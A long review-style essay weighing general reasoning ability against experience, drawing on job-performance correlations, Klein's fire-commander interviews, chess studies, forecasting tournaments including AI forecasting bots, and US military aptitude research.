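| General ability, 2022 estimate | 0.31 | 10% | HumRRO |
| General ability, this century | 0.22 | 5% | *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.40 | 16% | HumRRO |
| Work samples | 0.33 | 11% | HumRRO |
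| Experience | 0.18 | 3% | Plum |

The dispute over 0.51 and 0.31 is mostly about range restriction. Researchers usually test people who already have the job, and their scores may vary less than applicants' scores. Schmidt and Hunter raised their estimate to allow for this. Sackett and colleagues argued that they had raised it too far, because most of the employees had taken the test only for the study and had not been hired based on their scores. If employees' scores are two-thirds as spread out as applicants', the correction raises a correlation of 0.31 among employees to 0.44 among applicants.

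Critics of the revision reply that people tend to end up in jobs that suit their ability, even if no employer tests them. Employees in one occupation would then vary less in ability than its applicants, and much less than the whole population. If the critics are right, the revised estimate of 0.31 is too low, but it could still be closer to the truth than 0.51, since their argument doesn't show how large the correction should be.

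Experience can improve performance substantially even when the overall correlation between them is low. Schmidt and Hunter noted that experience predicts performance much better among people in their first five years in a job, after which further years bring little improvement. Suppose performance rises by one point a year for five years and then stops, workers' experience is spread evenly from zero to thirty years, and everything else that affects performance has a standard deviation of three points. The correlation between experience and performance will be only 0.20 across the whole workforce, 0.43 among workers in their first five years, and zero among the rest. Yet the average worker with five years' experience will outperform about 95% of beginners.

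A correlation of 0.18 is therefore compatible with experienced people having a large advantage over complete newcomers. Years of experience are also a crude measure of what someone has learned, which may be why job knowledge tests predict performance so much better. But knowledge depends on more than experience, since quick learners pick up more in the same time.

Ability continues to predict performance among experienced workers. In a large study of American military personnel, the correlation between ability and performance fell early in their service and then levelled off well above zero.

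### Outside the human range

Bilalić and colleagues give the standard deviation of chess ratings as about 200 Elo points, so at r = 0.24, each additional standard deviation of reasoning ability goes with about 48 more points. If this correlation also held for an AI system that reasons far better than any person, a system ten standard deviations above the average player in reasoning ability would be rated about 480 points higher than that player, still short of the usual level for an expert.

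This calculation is almost worthless as a forecast. IQ scores describe a person's rank among other people, fitted to a bell curve. On that curve, an IQ of 250, ten standard deviations above the general average, would occur in about one person in 10²³, far more people than have ever lived. The scale does not define how well such a person would reason. The highest IQ among the Oxfordshire children was 157.

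There is no reason to expect the relationship between intelligence and performance to stay linear. It could flatten, as it does in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays at random, or steepen if some strategies require holding more possibilities in mind than any human can. Chess engines play far better than the best humans, although they do so without general reasoning.

General ability strongly predicts success in job training, and in a study of beginners learning a simple piano piece, it explained about 30% of the differences in how fast they learned. This supports the idea that better reasoners need less experience. But these findings come from humans, who share much the same kind of brain, so we can't use them to estimate how little experience a very different learner would need.

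The correlational studies also provide almost no evidence about how people perform when they first encounter a domain. Nearly everyone in the chess samples had already practised, and researchers did not match highly intelligent people who had just learned the rules against less intelligent opponents with ten years of experience. Bilalić and colleagues measured practice by the logarithm of hours, which is undefined at zero, so their model cannot make a prediction for a player with no practice.

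## Field studies of experienced decision makers

Researchers in naturalistic decision making try to find out what experts have learned from experience, which ratings and test scores don't show. They interview and observe people such as fire commanders, nurses and army officers, who often have to make high-stakes decisions quickly. The field held its first conference in 1989, a year after the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacker. Gary Klein, a psychologist who helped found the field, recounts that experiments had by then made it fairly clear that people rarely list their options, estimate the probability and value of each outcome, and choose the option with the best total (Klein, 2008). He and his colleagues wanted to know what people do instead.

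### Interviews with fire commanders

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 American fire officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer first told the story of a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and asked what the officer had noticed at each point, what else the officer had considered, and why the officer had acted that way. Interviews usually took about two hours.

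The interviews covered 32 incidents and 156 decision points. A decision point was any moment when the officer could have acted differently, even if no alternative had occurred to them at the time. If an officer couldn't name an alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested an option themselves.

ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) reports that one fire chief told Klein at the start of an interview, "I don't make decisions". The researchers had expected officers in a hurry to compare only two options, but most didn't compare any. At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), the officers recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works in it. They compared options at 18 points and had to invent a course of action at the other 11.

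These figures depend on the officers' memories and the researchers' judgement. Some of the incidents had happened more than five years earlier, and an officer who rejected an option within a second might not remember it. The researchers also had no formal check on whether two people would classify the same decision alike. However, the interviewers first pressed officers for comparisons between options and accepted other descriptions only when that failed, which should have made the main finding less likely. Klein and colleagues presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence. They studied how the officers made decisions and did not assess whether those decisions were correct.

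In one incident, an oil tank ruptured and caught fire at a pumping station, and the local fire chiefs faced flames more than fifty feet high, with no water at the site and a wind chill of −40 degrees. They compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points, while officers did so at only 10 of the 134 points in all the other incidents. The chiefs argued for two days, accomplished little, and took the third day off to plan. They then brought in consultants who had dealt with fires of this size and who immediately saw what to do. Nothing suggests that the consultants were better reasoners than the chiefs, so the case is evidence for the value of experience. But the experience had to be with similar fires, since years of fighting ordinary ones had not prepared the chiefs for this one.

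### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and his colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. A commander first recognises the situation as a familiar type, and so knows which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next and which action usually works. The commander then imagines carrying out that action under the present conditions and goes ahead if it seems likely to work. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or considers the next most typical action. The commander takes the first option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If events then contradict the commander's expectations, the situation has to be reassessed.

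In one incident, a commander answered a call about a suspected fire in the basement of an apartment building. He saw no smoke from the front and expected burning trash, but in the basement he found flames climbing the laundry chute. He recognised it as a fire spreading up a vertical shaft. The usual response is to attack from above, so he sent a hose to the second floor. He judged the fire containable and never considered evacuating the building.

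But the fire had already passed the third floor, and when he went back outside, he saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front, which did not fit a containable fire. He pictured the flames reaching the top of the chute, hitting the fourth-floor ceiling and spreading along the hall toward the front. His main goal changed from putting out the fire to rescuing the residents, so he called for more crews to search the fourth floor and keep the front stairway clear.

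A rescue from a highway overpass shows the mental simulation step more clearly. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the metal supports of a sign. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens at the front, and he realised that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason and could not find a simple enough way to adapt it. Then he thought of the belts that firefighters use to attach themselves to ladders, which can fasten from behind with one buckle. He considered all three options in less than a minute.

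The belt was too large for her, and she slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of firefighters on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterward that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He hadn't thought of it because ropes were no longer a standard rescue tool. A newcomer without his training might have thought of using one, though perhaps not in under a minute.

Much of what commanders know is hard to turn into rules for newcomers. "Leave if the roof is about to collapse" is useless to someone who can't tell when that is. At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander knew that the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were hitting the source of the fire. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was deeper inside. His crew then reported that part of the roof felt spongy. He went up to check, because all roofs can feel spongy to inexperienced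 people, and then ordered everyone off. An intelligent newcomer could quickly learn the rule about smoke from a book, but would probably need experience on roofs to recognize when one is about to collapse.

### Tests with commanders and chess players

Klein (1989), in *Strategies of Decision Making*, reports similar findings about military officers. During a five-hour exercise, an army brigade's planning staff made 27 decisions, and only one showed any sign that the staff had compared options. In one case, an officer wanted to lay mines at a narrow point on a wooded road and shell the enemy when they stopped. His colleagues objected that no one could be there to direct the artillery. Someone suggested scatterable mines, but these do not work among trees. The officer considered open ground only after these objections.

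Klein and his colleagues studied more than 150 experienced decision makers, including tank platoon leaders and battle commanders. Even in non-routine incidents, these people made 50 to 80% of their decisions by recognition, compared with as little as 40% for novices. When experienced people deliberated, they thought more about the situation, while novices thought more about which response to choose.

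Klein concedes that recognition cannot guarantee the best course of action, which matters when an officer has to prepare for the worst an opponent might do. The US Marine Corps adopted his recognition-primed decision model in its 1996 manual on command, according to the manual's author in ShadowBox Training's *RPD*. The adoption shows that officers found the model convincing, but not that it made them fight better.

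Chess allows a more direct test, because strong players and computers can rate the quality of each move. If the model is right, the first move that occurs to an experienced player should usually be good. Klein and three colleagues found in 1995 that players' first ideas were much better than chance. Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, compared first ideas with later ones. They asked 34 players, including grandmasters, for an immediate choice, then for other candidate moves, and finally for the best move. Quality declined from the first idea to the second and again to the third. Time pressure hurt the weaker players but not the strongest group.

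In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 92 generally weaker players. The players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add alternatives and four minutes to make a final choice. They kept their first move only 37% of the time, and their first ideas were not significantly better than their later ones. The first idea may therefore have an advantage only at a high level of skill. Higher-rated players tended to list more candidate moves, although the researchers had predicted fewer. Both studies used the same four positions, so the results might differ in other kinds of position.

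Limiting players' time to think is another way to test the model. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) examined a top grandmaster who played about half a dozen other grandmasters at once. He had little time to calculate, yet he played only slightly below his usual strength, which suggests that he relied mainly on patterns he had already learned. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) disputes this kind of inference because players still calculate in fast games, and better players do so more accurately. Even with plenty of time, a person can examine only a small number of moves, so the grandmaster's results don't show how much an opponent could gain by calculating thousands of times faster.

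### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of judgement, came to the subject with the opposite experience from Klein's. As a young man he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure that he could tell who would do well, but later results showed that his predictions were almost worthless. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out to explore their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that a professional's intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold:

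1. The environment has stable regularities, so that the cues a person can observe are reliably related to what happens next.
2. The person has had enough opportunity to learn those regularities, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

A feeling of confidence is a poor substitute for either, since people can feel just as sure when they have no skill.

Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock picking fails the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted that a share would rise, traders would already have bid up its price. Long-term political forecasting also fails it, and subject experts have a poor record at it. Firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has unexpected damage fail the second condition.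 There may be signs that the building is about to collapse, but the firefighters have had no chance to learn them.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes kind learning environments, where accurate feedback teaches the right lessons, from wicked ones, where feedback teaches the wrong lessons. In his best-known example, an early twentieth-century physician often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to check, without washing his hands between patients, and they soon fell ill. Each success made him more confident, but he was spreading the disease himself, so more years of practice would not have corrected his mistake.

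In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed evidence on which professions develop real expertise. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some of their tasks and badly at others.

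Apart from chess masters, few people in the first group face an opponent, while several in the second deal with people who may be trying to mislead them, such as job applicants, defendants and foreign governments. Auditors fit the same pattern, since they may be good at assessing ordinary accounts but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, which someone has tried to hide. But deception can't be the whole explanation, because clinical psychologists also do poorly, and most of their patients presumably want an accurate diagnosis.

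### Opponents who adapt

Some regularities hold against any opponent. Scatterable mines work badly in woods, vehicles need fuel, and soldiers need sleep, so a veteran's knowledge of terrain, equipment and human limits should remain useful against a new enemy. Kahneman and Klein accordingly count war, like poker, as an environment where good choices reliably improve the odds, though the outcome is uncertain. But an opponent can change codes, routes, routines and tactics as soon as they become too easy to recognise, and a veteran who still trusts the old patterns may do worse than someone who never learned them.

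People on opposite sides of a contest can also learn different lessons from it. *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making* (Klein, 2015) discusses an experiment in which experienced burglars and police officers judged which houses were more attractive to burgle. The burglars paid most attention to whether a house had an alarm, while the police paid most attention to how easily someone could get in through ground-floor doors and windows. Long experience of burglary had not taught the police to judge houses as burglars do, possibly because they saw the houses that burglars chose and not the ones they passed by.

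An opponent can deliberately make a learning environment wicked. A poker player might fold to several small bluffs to teach the other player that bluffing works, then call a large one. Someone who always takes the first workable option is also easier to predict, especially for an opponent who has studied the same manuals and knows which option comes first.

*Understanding a Player's Decision-Making Process in Team Sports* reviews four studies of the recognition-primed model. In one, expert rugby league players made decisions with little conscious thought when the situation was typical. In another, players had to think more deliberately as situations became less typical. An opponent who creates an unfamiliar situation can therefore force an expert to stop and reason, which should help the better reasoner. But to do this deliberately, a newcomer has to know what the expert would find unfamiliar.

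Experience can help people notice a danger even when they don't understand it. In another fire that Klein and colleagues studied, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was getting very hot but was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The source of the fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense", but the researchers thought he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally would.

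### Where a strong newcomer might fit in

Field researchers seldom compare veterans with people who reason better but have no experience. The fireground study had no novices, so the researchers or officers usually imagined what a novice would have done. At a chemical plant fire, for example, the commander cooled the storage tanks with water and then switched to foam to smother the flames. The researchers thought a novice might have used both at once, which would have diluted the foam. A good chemist who had never fought a fire might have worked out the right order. But the commander also judged from the steam and heat waves when the tanks were cool enough to switch, which the chemist might not have been able to do.

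Kahneman and Klein explain that researchers usually rely on colleagues' opinions to choose experts, because few professions have anything like a chess rating. This adds to the difficulty, since officers who rise to command may be both more experienced and better at reasoning than their colleagues, and interviews can't separate the effects of experience and reasoning.

Statistical formulas provide some indirect evidence about newcomers. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with professional judgement. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and neither was clearly better in the other 65. Like a newcomer, a formula has no direct experience, but it draws on records of many past cases, so its success is partly due to second-hand experience. It can also detect weak patterns that people miss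 and apply them consistently.

A newcomer could outperform a veteran just by applying the veteran's own method more consistently. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from their personality test profiles. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated how that person weighed the test results. On new cases, the formulas, which applied the same weights every time, were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

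Kahneman and Klein note that such formulas need a large set of similar cases, a measurable outcome and conditions that are unlikely to change. An opponent who adapts can change those conditions. Teaching newcomers what veterans know has the same weakness. Researchers identified the cues that neonatal nurses used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature, and turned them into a training programme for new nurses. Those cues stayed useful because sick infants do not try to mislead nurses. An enemy can change its habits, so cues about them may be out of date before a newcomer has learned them.

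## Forecasting tournaments between generalists and subject experts

In a forecasting tournament, subject experts and good general reasoners answer the same questions, and the outcomes show who was right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock started this line of research in the 1980s. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock had noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going.

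Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than specialists from other fields, though both beat students who had read only a short briefing. Some knowledge helped, but the benefit soon levelled off. Even in their own areas, people often struggled to beat simple statistical models, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*

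The experts' style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything, and foxes, who looked for the right perspective on each problem. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary in *Book Review* (2016), hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, and foxes did a little better. Tetlock could not yet compare the experts with amateurs with proven forecasting skill, because nobody had identified any.

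### The Good Judgment Project

After American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, their research arm, IARPA, paid five teams to compete from 2011 to 2015 at forecasting world events. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock et al., 2014) describes more than 200 questions chosen by the intelligence community, on subjects such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. The teams competed on Brier scores, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won.

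The project's forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. Each year it named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. Their accuracy improved the next year, when it should have fallen toward the average if they had only been lucky. Teamwork accounts for some of the improvement, since the project found that ordinary volunteers also forecast better in teams.

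Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events. Fluid intelligence correlated with accuracy at about 0.23, almost the same as its correlation with chess skill. Political knowledge correlated with accuracy at 0.20, so each explained only 4 or 5% of the variance in accuracy. The volunteers were above average in both, and range restriction may have weakened both correlations. How often people updated their forecasts was a much better predictor, at about 0.49, though frequent updaters also benefit from fresher news.

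Superforecasters are new to most of the subjects they forecast but experienced at forecasting. They answer dozens of questions a year and get a score for each, which is more feedback than most political experts ever receive. Their success is evidence that this practice, together with good reasoning, can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. It is weaker evidence about what reasoning could do without practice.

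### The claim about intelligence analysts

In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepted messages and other secrets. The publisher's description of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* includes a similar claim that the book's methods outperform analysts with classified data. If true, this would be strong evidence for general reasoning, because the forecasters would have beaten people with both professional experience and better information.

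The main evidence is a study in which Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues compared the project with a prediction market on the intelligence agencies' classified network. In such a market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) estimate that the market received 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, who traded in points rather than money. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23, and the project's best method had 0.15, about 35% lower.

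This was not a test of superforecasters. The method pooled forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research examined the study in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and found that the result depended heavily on how the project combined its forecasts:

| How the project pooled its volunteers' forecasts | Result against the analysts' market |
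|---|---|
| Simple average | Notably worse |
| Prediction market | About equal |
| Best algorithm, "All Surveys Logit" | About 35% better |

The algorithm took people's most recent forecasts and gave more weight to those with better track records, more expertise and stronger results on psychological tests. It then pushed the weighted average toward 0 or 1. This last step helps because an average is too cautious when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose five people start at even odds, and each sees a separate clue that favours an event by 7 to 3. Each of them says 70%, and so does the average. But someone who had seen all five clues would reach odds of

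(7/3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1,

or about 98.6%. Real forecasters share much of their evidence, so the project used data to set the size of the push.

Goldstein and colleagues chose this algorithm after seeing the results, which could exaggerate its advantage, but they said several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it. A more serious problem is that nobody applied the algorithm to the analysts' forecasts. When both groups used a market, they were about equally accurate, so the pooling method could explain the whole gap.

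However, the algorithm also selects people, because it identifies the better forecasters and gives them more weight. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, conceded in their reply to the review that there are no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, but noted that in the following year a market of only superforecasters was about as accurate as the algorithm. This suggests that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market too, but the inference combines results from two different years and treats the lack of a significant difference as equality. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues also found that small elite crowds beat larger ones, while markets and polls were statistically tied. Choosing people by their track record therefore seems to help in both markets and polls.

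Even the tie is surprising, since the volunteers had no classified information. But the analysts' market may not have measured expertise well. One commenter on the review noted that analysts could have been betting outside their fields, such as a specialist in the Horn of Africa betting on the rouble.

Analysts usually write reports, and *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) found reports less accurate than the prediction market. To score the reports, readers had to turn phrases into probabilities. Leech and Yagudin cite David Mandel's finding that the readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so a report's apparent accuracy depended on who read it. In *Too soon to tell* (2019), Mandel adds that the analysts who chose to join the market may have been better forecasters than their colleagues.

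### Direct comparisons with experts

Leech and Yagudin found few studies that compared generalists with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3% better.

In a larger comparison in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups performed about equally overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

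AI experts predicted recent AI progress better than superforecasters did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters often start from how often similar things have happened before, which may mislead them in a field that is changing unusually fast.

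### AI systems against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

In July 2026 the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute's test of equal accuracy between Cassi and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data were quite compatible with no difference.

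The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they usually discuss and update them. The company sells their forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the project's own experiments support its point about teams. The comparison also put the AI systems at a disadvantage, because each had to match the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than a single member's forecast.

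The forecasting platform Metaculus uses live human opponents. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus combined each group's answers. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports the result as a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, this is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

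where both probabilities are for what actually happened. The bots averaged −1.25, which means they typically gave the true outcome a probability about 1% lower than the professionals did. A year earlier the score was −20.03, or about 18% lower. Metaculus put the 95% confidence interval for the spring score at −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead could have been luck. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

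The bots were closer still in the summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a score of −0.26, and only four professionals beat every bot. Pooling mattered here too, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

### Against the market price

Forecasters on ForecastBench can see a market price for each market question, so a good score may show only that they copied it. In *The Copier Line* (August 2026), a writer using the name Dominus compared 527 entries with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because, among hundreds of forecasters with no real advantage, a few will beat the market by luck.

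The test is slightly harsher than it sounds because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due. The price in the prompt was ten days older and somewhat less accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.084 instead of 0.077. Even so, 75% of the entries on the public leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price. The institute's baseline models improved greatly when they were given the price, but they would have done better still by submitting it unchanged.

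Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market. Both passed the test without the correction, which Dominus argues is fair because others had singled them out in advance. The evidence for the superforecasters comes from only 57 questions, on which their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, measures how much a forecast improves predictions made from the market price alone. Across 25 rounds, standard language models added about 0.001 nats per forecast and did not improve over two years. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats in the single round with human data, enough to raise the probability assigned to the true outcome by about 9%. Systems that did their own research, as Cassi's does, seemed to add somewhat more than standard models,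 but the evidence was weak.

These results are compatible with parity because they answer different questions:

| Measure | What the AI systems had to match | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Median of superforecasters in July 2024 | Half from datasets, half from markets | No clear difference for the best systems |
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | Ten professionals forecasting at the same time | 99 written for the tournament | Professionals ahead by 1.25 points, possibly by luck |
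| Dominus's test | Market price on the day forecasts were due | Markets only | 442 of 527 entries worse, none reliably better |

Dataset questions favour AI systems because the answers depend on looking up records and calculating how often things happen. Market questions favour anyone who relies on the market price, especially since about half of those prices are within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. The Metaculus questions offer fewer shortcuts, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

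The bots' progress may come from doing more research rather than from reasoning better. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville thinks people often use judgement because the full analysis would take too long. An AI system that does the full analysis gains from the extra hours of work, as a larger team of people would.

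### How adversarial forecasting is

Most forecasting questions, such as who will win an election or what the price of oil will be, involve no opponent trying to make the forecaster wrong, and rivals in a tournament usually can't interfere with one another's answers. The events may involve adversaries, such as two governments close to war, but predicting whether they will fight is easier than outwitting either of them. As the last section explained, long-term politics also lacks the stable patterns that experts need to develop reliable intuition, so experience should help unusually little there.

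Beating a market price is a more adversarial test. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens, a trader who buys it for 60 cents profits on average only if the event's true chance is above 60%, and the seller is betting that it isn't. The price therefore reflects the knowledge of people trying to win, including specialists and insiders, and someone who reliably beats it has found something they missed.

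Some AI developers say they have done this. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports a founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This may be consistent with Dominus's findings, because a trader can skip every well-priced contract, while ForecastBench scores an answer to every question. Alexander thinks speed and diligence explain part of such profits, since an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and competitors with similar systems were going after the rest.

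## Military tests of aptitude against experience

The American armed forces test recruits' aptitude before they serve, record how long they have served, and can give hundreds of them the same task under the same conditions. This makes ability and experience easier to compare than in a chess club or an office. The Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) covers mathematics and verbal skills and ranks each recruit against American youth, so a recruit who scores 60 did better than about 60% of young Americans.

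The services sort these scores into categories. Category I starts at the 93rd percentile, II at the 65th, IIIA at the 50th, IIIB at the 31st and IV at the 10th, and the law excludes anyone below that. If ability follows a bell curve, the middle of category IIIA is 0.43 standard deviations above the middle of IIIB, or about 6 points on an IQ scale. The middles of categories I and II are about 14 points apart.

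### Shooting down simulated aircraft

Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators*, tested soldiers who operate Patriot, a missile system that shoots down aircraft, in air battles on a training simulator. The researchers recorded the damage to what the soldiers were defending, how many hostile aircraft they destroyed, how many missiles they used and how well they survived. A difference of one category on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) affected the results at least as much as a year of experience as an operator.

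Jennifer Kavanagh's 2005 review for RAND, the research organisation that also published the Patriot study, reports that 218 of the 315 soldiers served in operational units and 97 were in training. The study's model predicts that category I soldiers would destroy 53 of 78 hostile aircraft and category IV soldiers 42. Category I soldiers would also allow 10 hits on the sites they were defending, compared with 14 for category IV soldiers, and use 20 missiles rather than 24 for every ten correct kills.

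On battlefield survival, each percentile point of AFQT added 0.014 standard deviations, and each month of experience added 0.015. Moving from the middle of category IIIB to the middle of IIIA therefore added 0.24 standard deviations, the same as 16 months of experience. Kavanagh's appendix labels the experience figure as yearly in one place and monthly in another, but only the monthly reading fits the study's conclusion. Across the 13 such outcomes in the appendix, the AFQT estimate was at least twice its standard error in 11, and the experience estimate was in only 3.

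The model also counted service in an operational unit as experience, separately from months as an operator. Soldiers in these units survived better than trainees by 0.40 standard deviations. A year of experience raised their lead to 0.58, which equals the effect of 41 percentile points on the AFQT. A trainee with no experience would need a score around the 91st percentile to match an average soldier with a year in a unit. Being in a unit gave no clear advantage in protecting the defended sites, so a trainee would need a much smaller lead in aptitude to match the soldier there.

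The attackers were simulated, so they could not study the operators and exploit their habits. Real operations may also depend on skills that matter less in a simulator. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired on eleven targets, two of which were friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified. Three crew members died, and the Army's board of inquiry called for another look at how much expertise the operators need.

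### Teams of signallers

*Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators* (Winkler, Fernandez and Polich, 1992) provides a cleaner comparison. Teams of three soldiers had a limited time to set up a simulated battlefield network, with two soldiers at terminals and one at a relay. The study tested 240 teams of new graduates from the Army's signal school and 84 teams from active-duty battalions. The researchers assigned soldiers to teams at random, so the ablest could not choose to work together.

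Kavanagh's review gives the predicted success rates:

| Team's average AFQT category | New graduates | Active-duty soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| I | 76% | 89% |
| II | 60% | 80% |
| IIIA | 40% | 63% |
| IIIB | 25% | 47% |
| IV | 13% | 29% |

The top and bottom rows are extrapolations, since few teams had averages that high or low. In the middle rows, new graduates needed an aptitude lead of slightly more than one category to match active-duty soldiers. Aptitude mattered about as much for experienced teams as for inexperienced ones.

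Individual operators with higher scores also did better on tasks such as cabling a terminal or aligning a radio, but by only 5 to 8 percentage points per category. Team results differed by about 16 points between categories IIIA and IIIB. A small difference in individual reliability can have a large effect when everyone has to get their part right. If three people each succeed 90% of the time, all three succeed 73% of the time. If each succeeds 84% of the time, all three succeed only 59% of the time.

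In another test, 187 teams of graduates had to find six faults that the researchers had put into a working network. The model predicts that 60% of teams with a category IIIA average would find at least two, compared with 43% of teams with a IIIB average. The faults stayed in place, whereas an enemy who jams radios can change frequency when the operators work around the jamming.

### Tank crews and better tanks

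Kavanagh reports that Scribner and three colleagues (1986) analysed 1,131 firing scores from tank crews on a standard gunnery course. Their coefficients imply that raising the gunner's AFQT score from the 20th to the 60th percentile improves the crew's score by about 25%, and that the same change in the tank commander's AFQT score improves it by about 18%. Kavanagh's text gives higher figures, 34% and 20%, which do not follow from the coefficients. The gunner's experience mattered less. A crew whose gunner had two years in the position would score about 8% higher than one whose gunner had one month.

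Better equipment can reduce the value of aptitude. Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek (2019), in *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality*, a review for the Institute for Defense Analyses, report that crews with high AFQT scores shot much better than other crews in the older M-60 tank but hardly any better in the newer M-1. They think the M-1 is easier to use, which would help low scorers most. If so, reasoning by the tank's designers may have substituted for reasoning by its crew.

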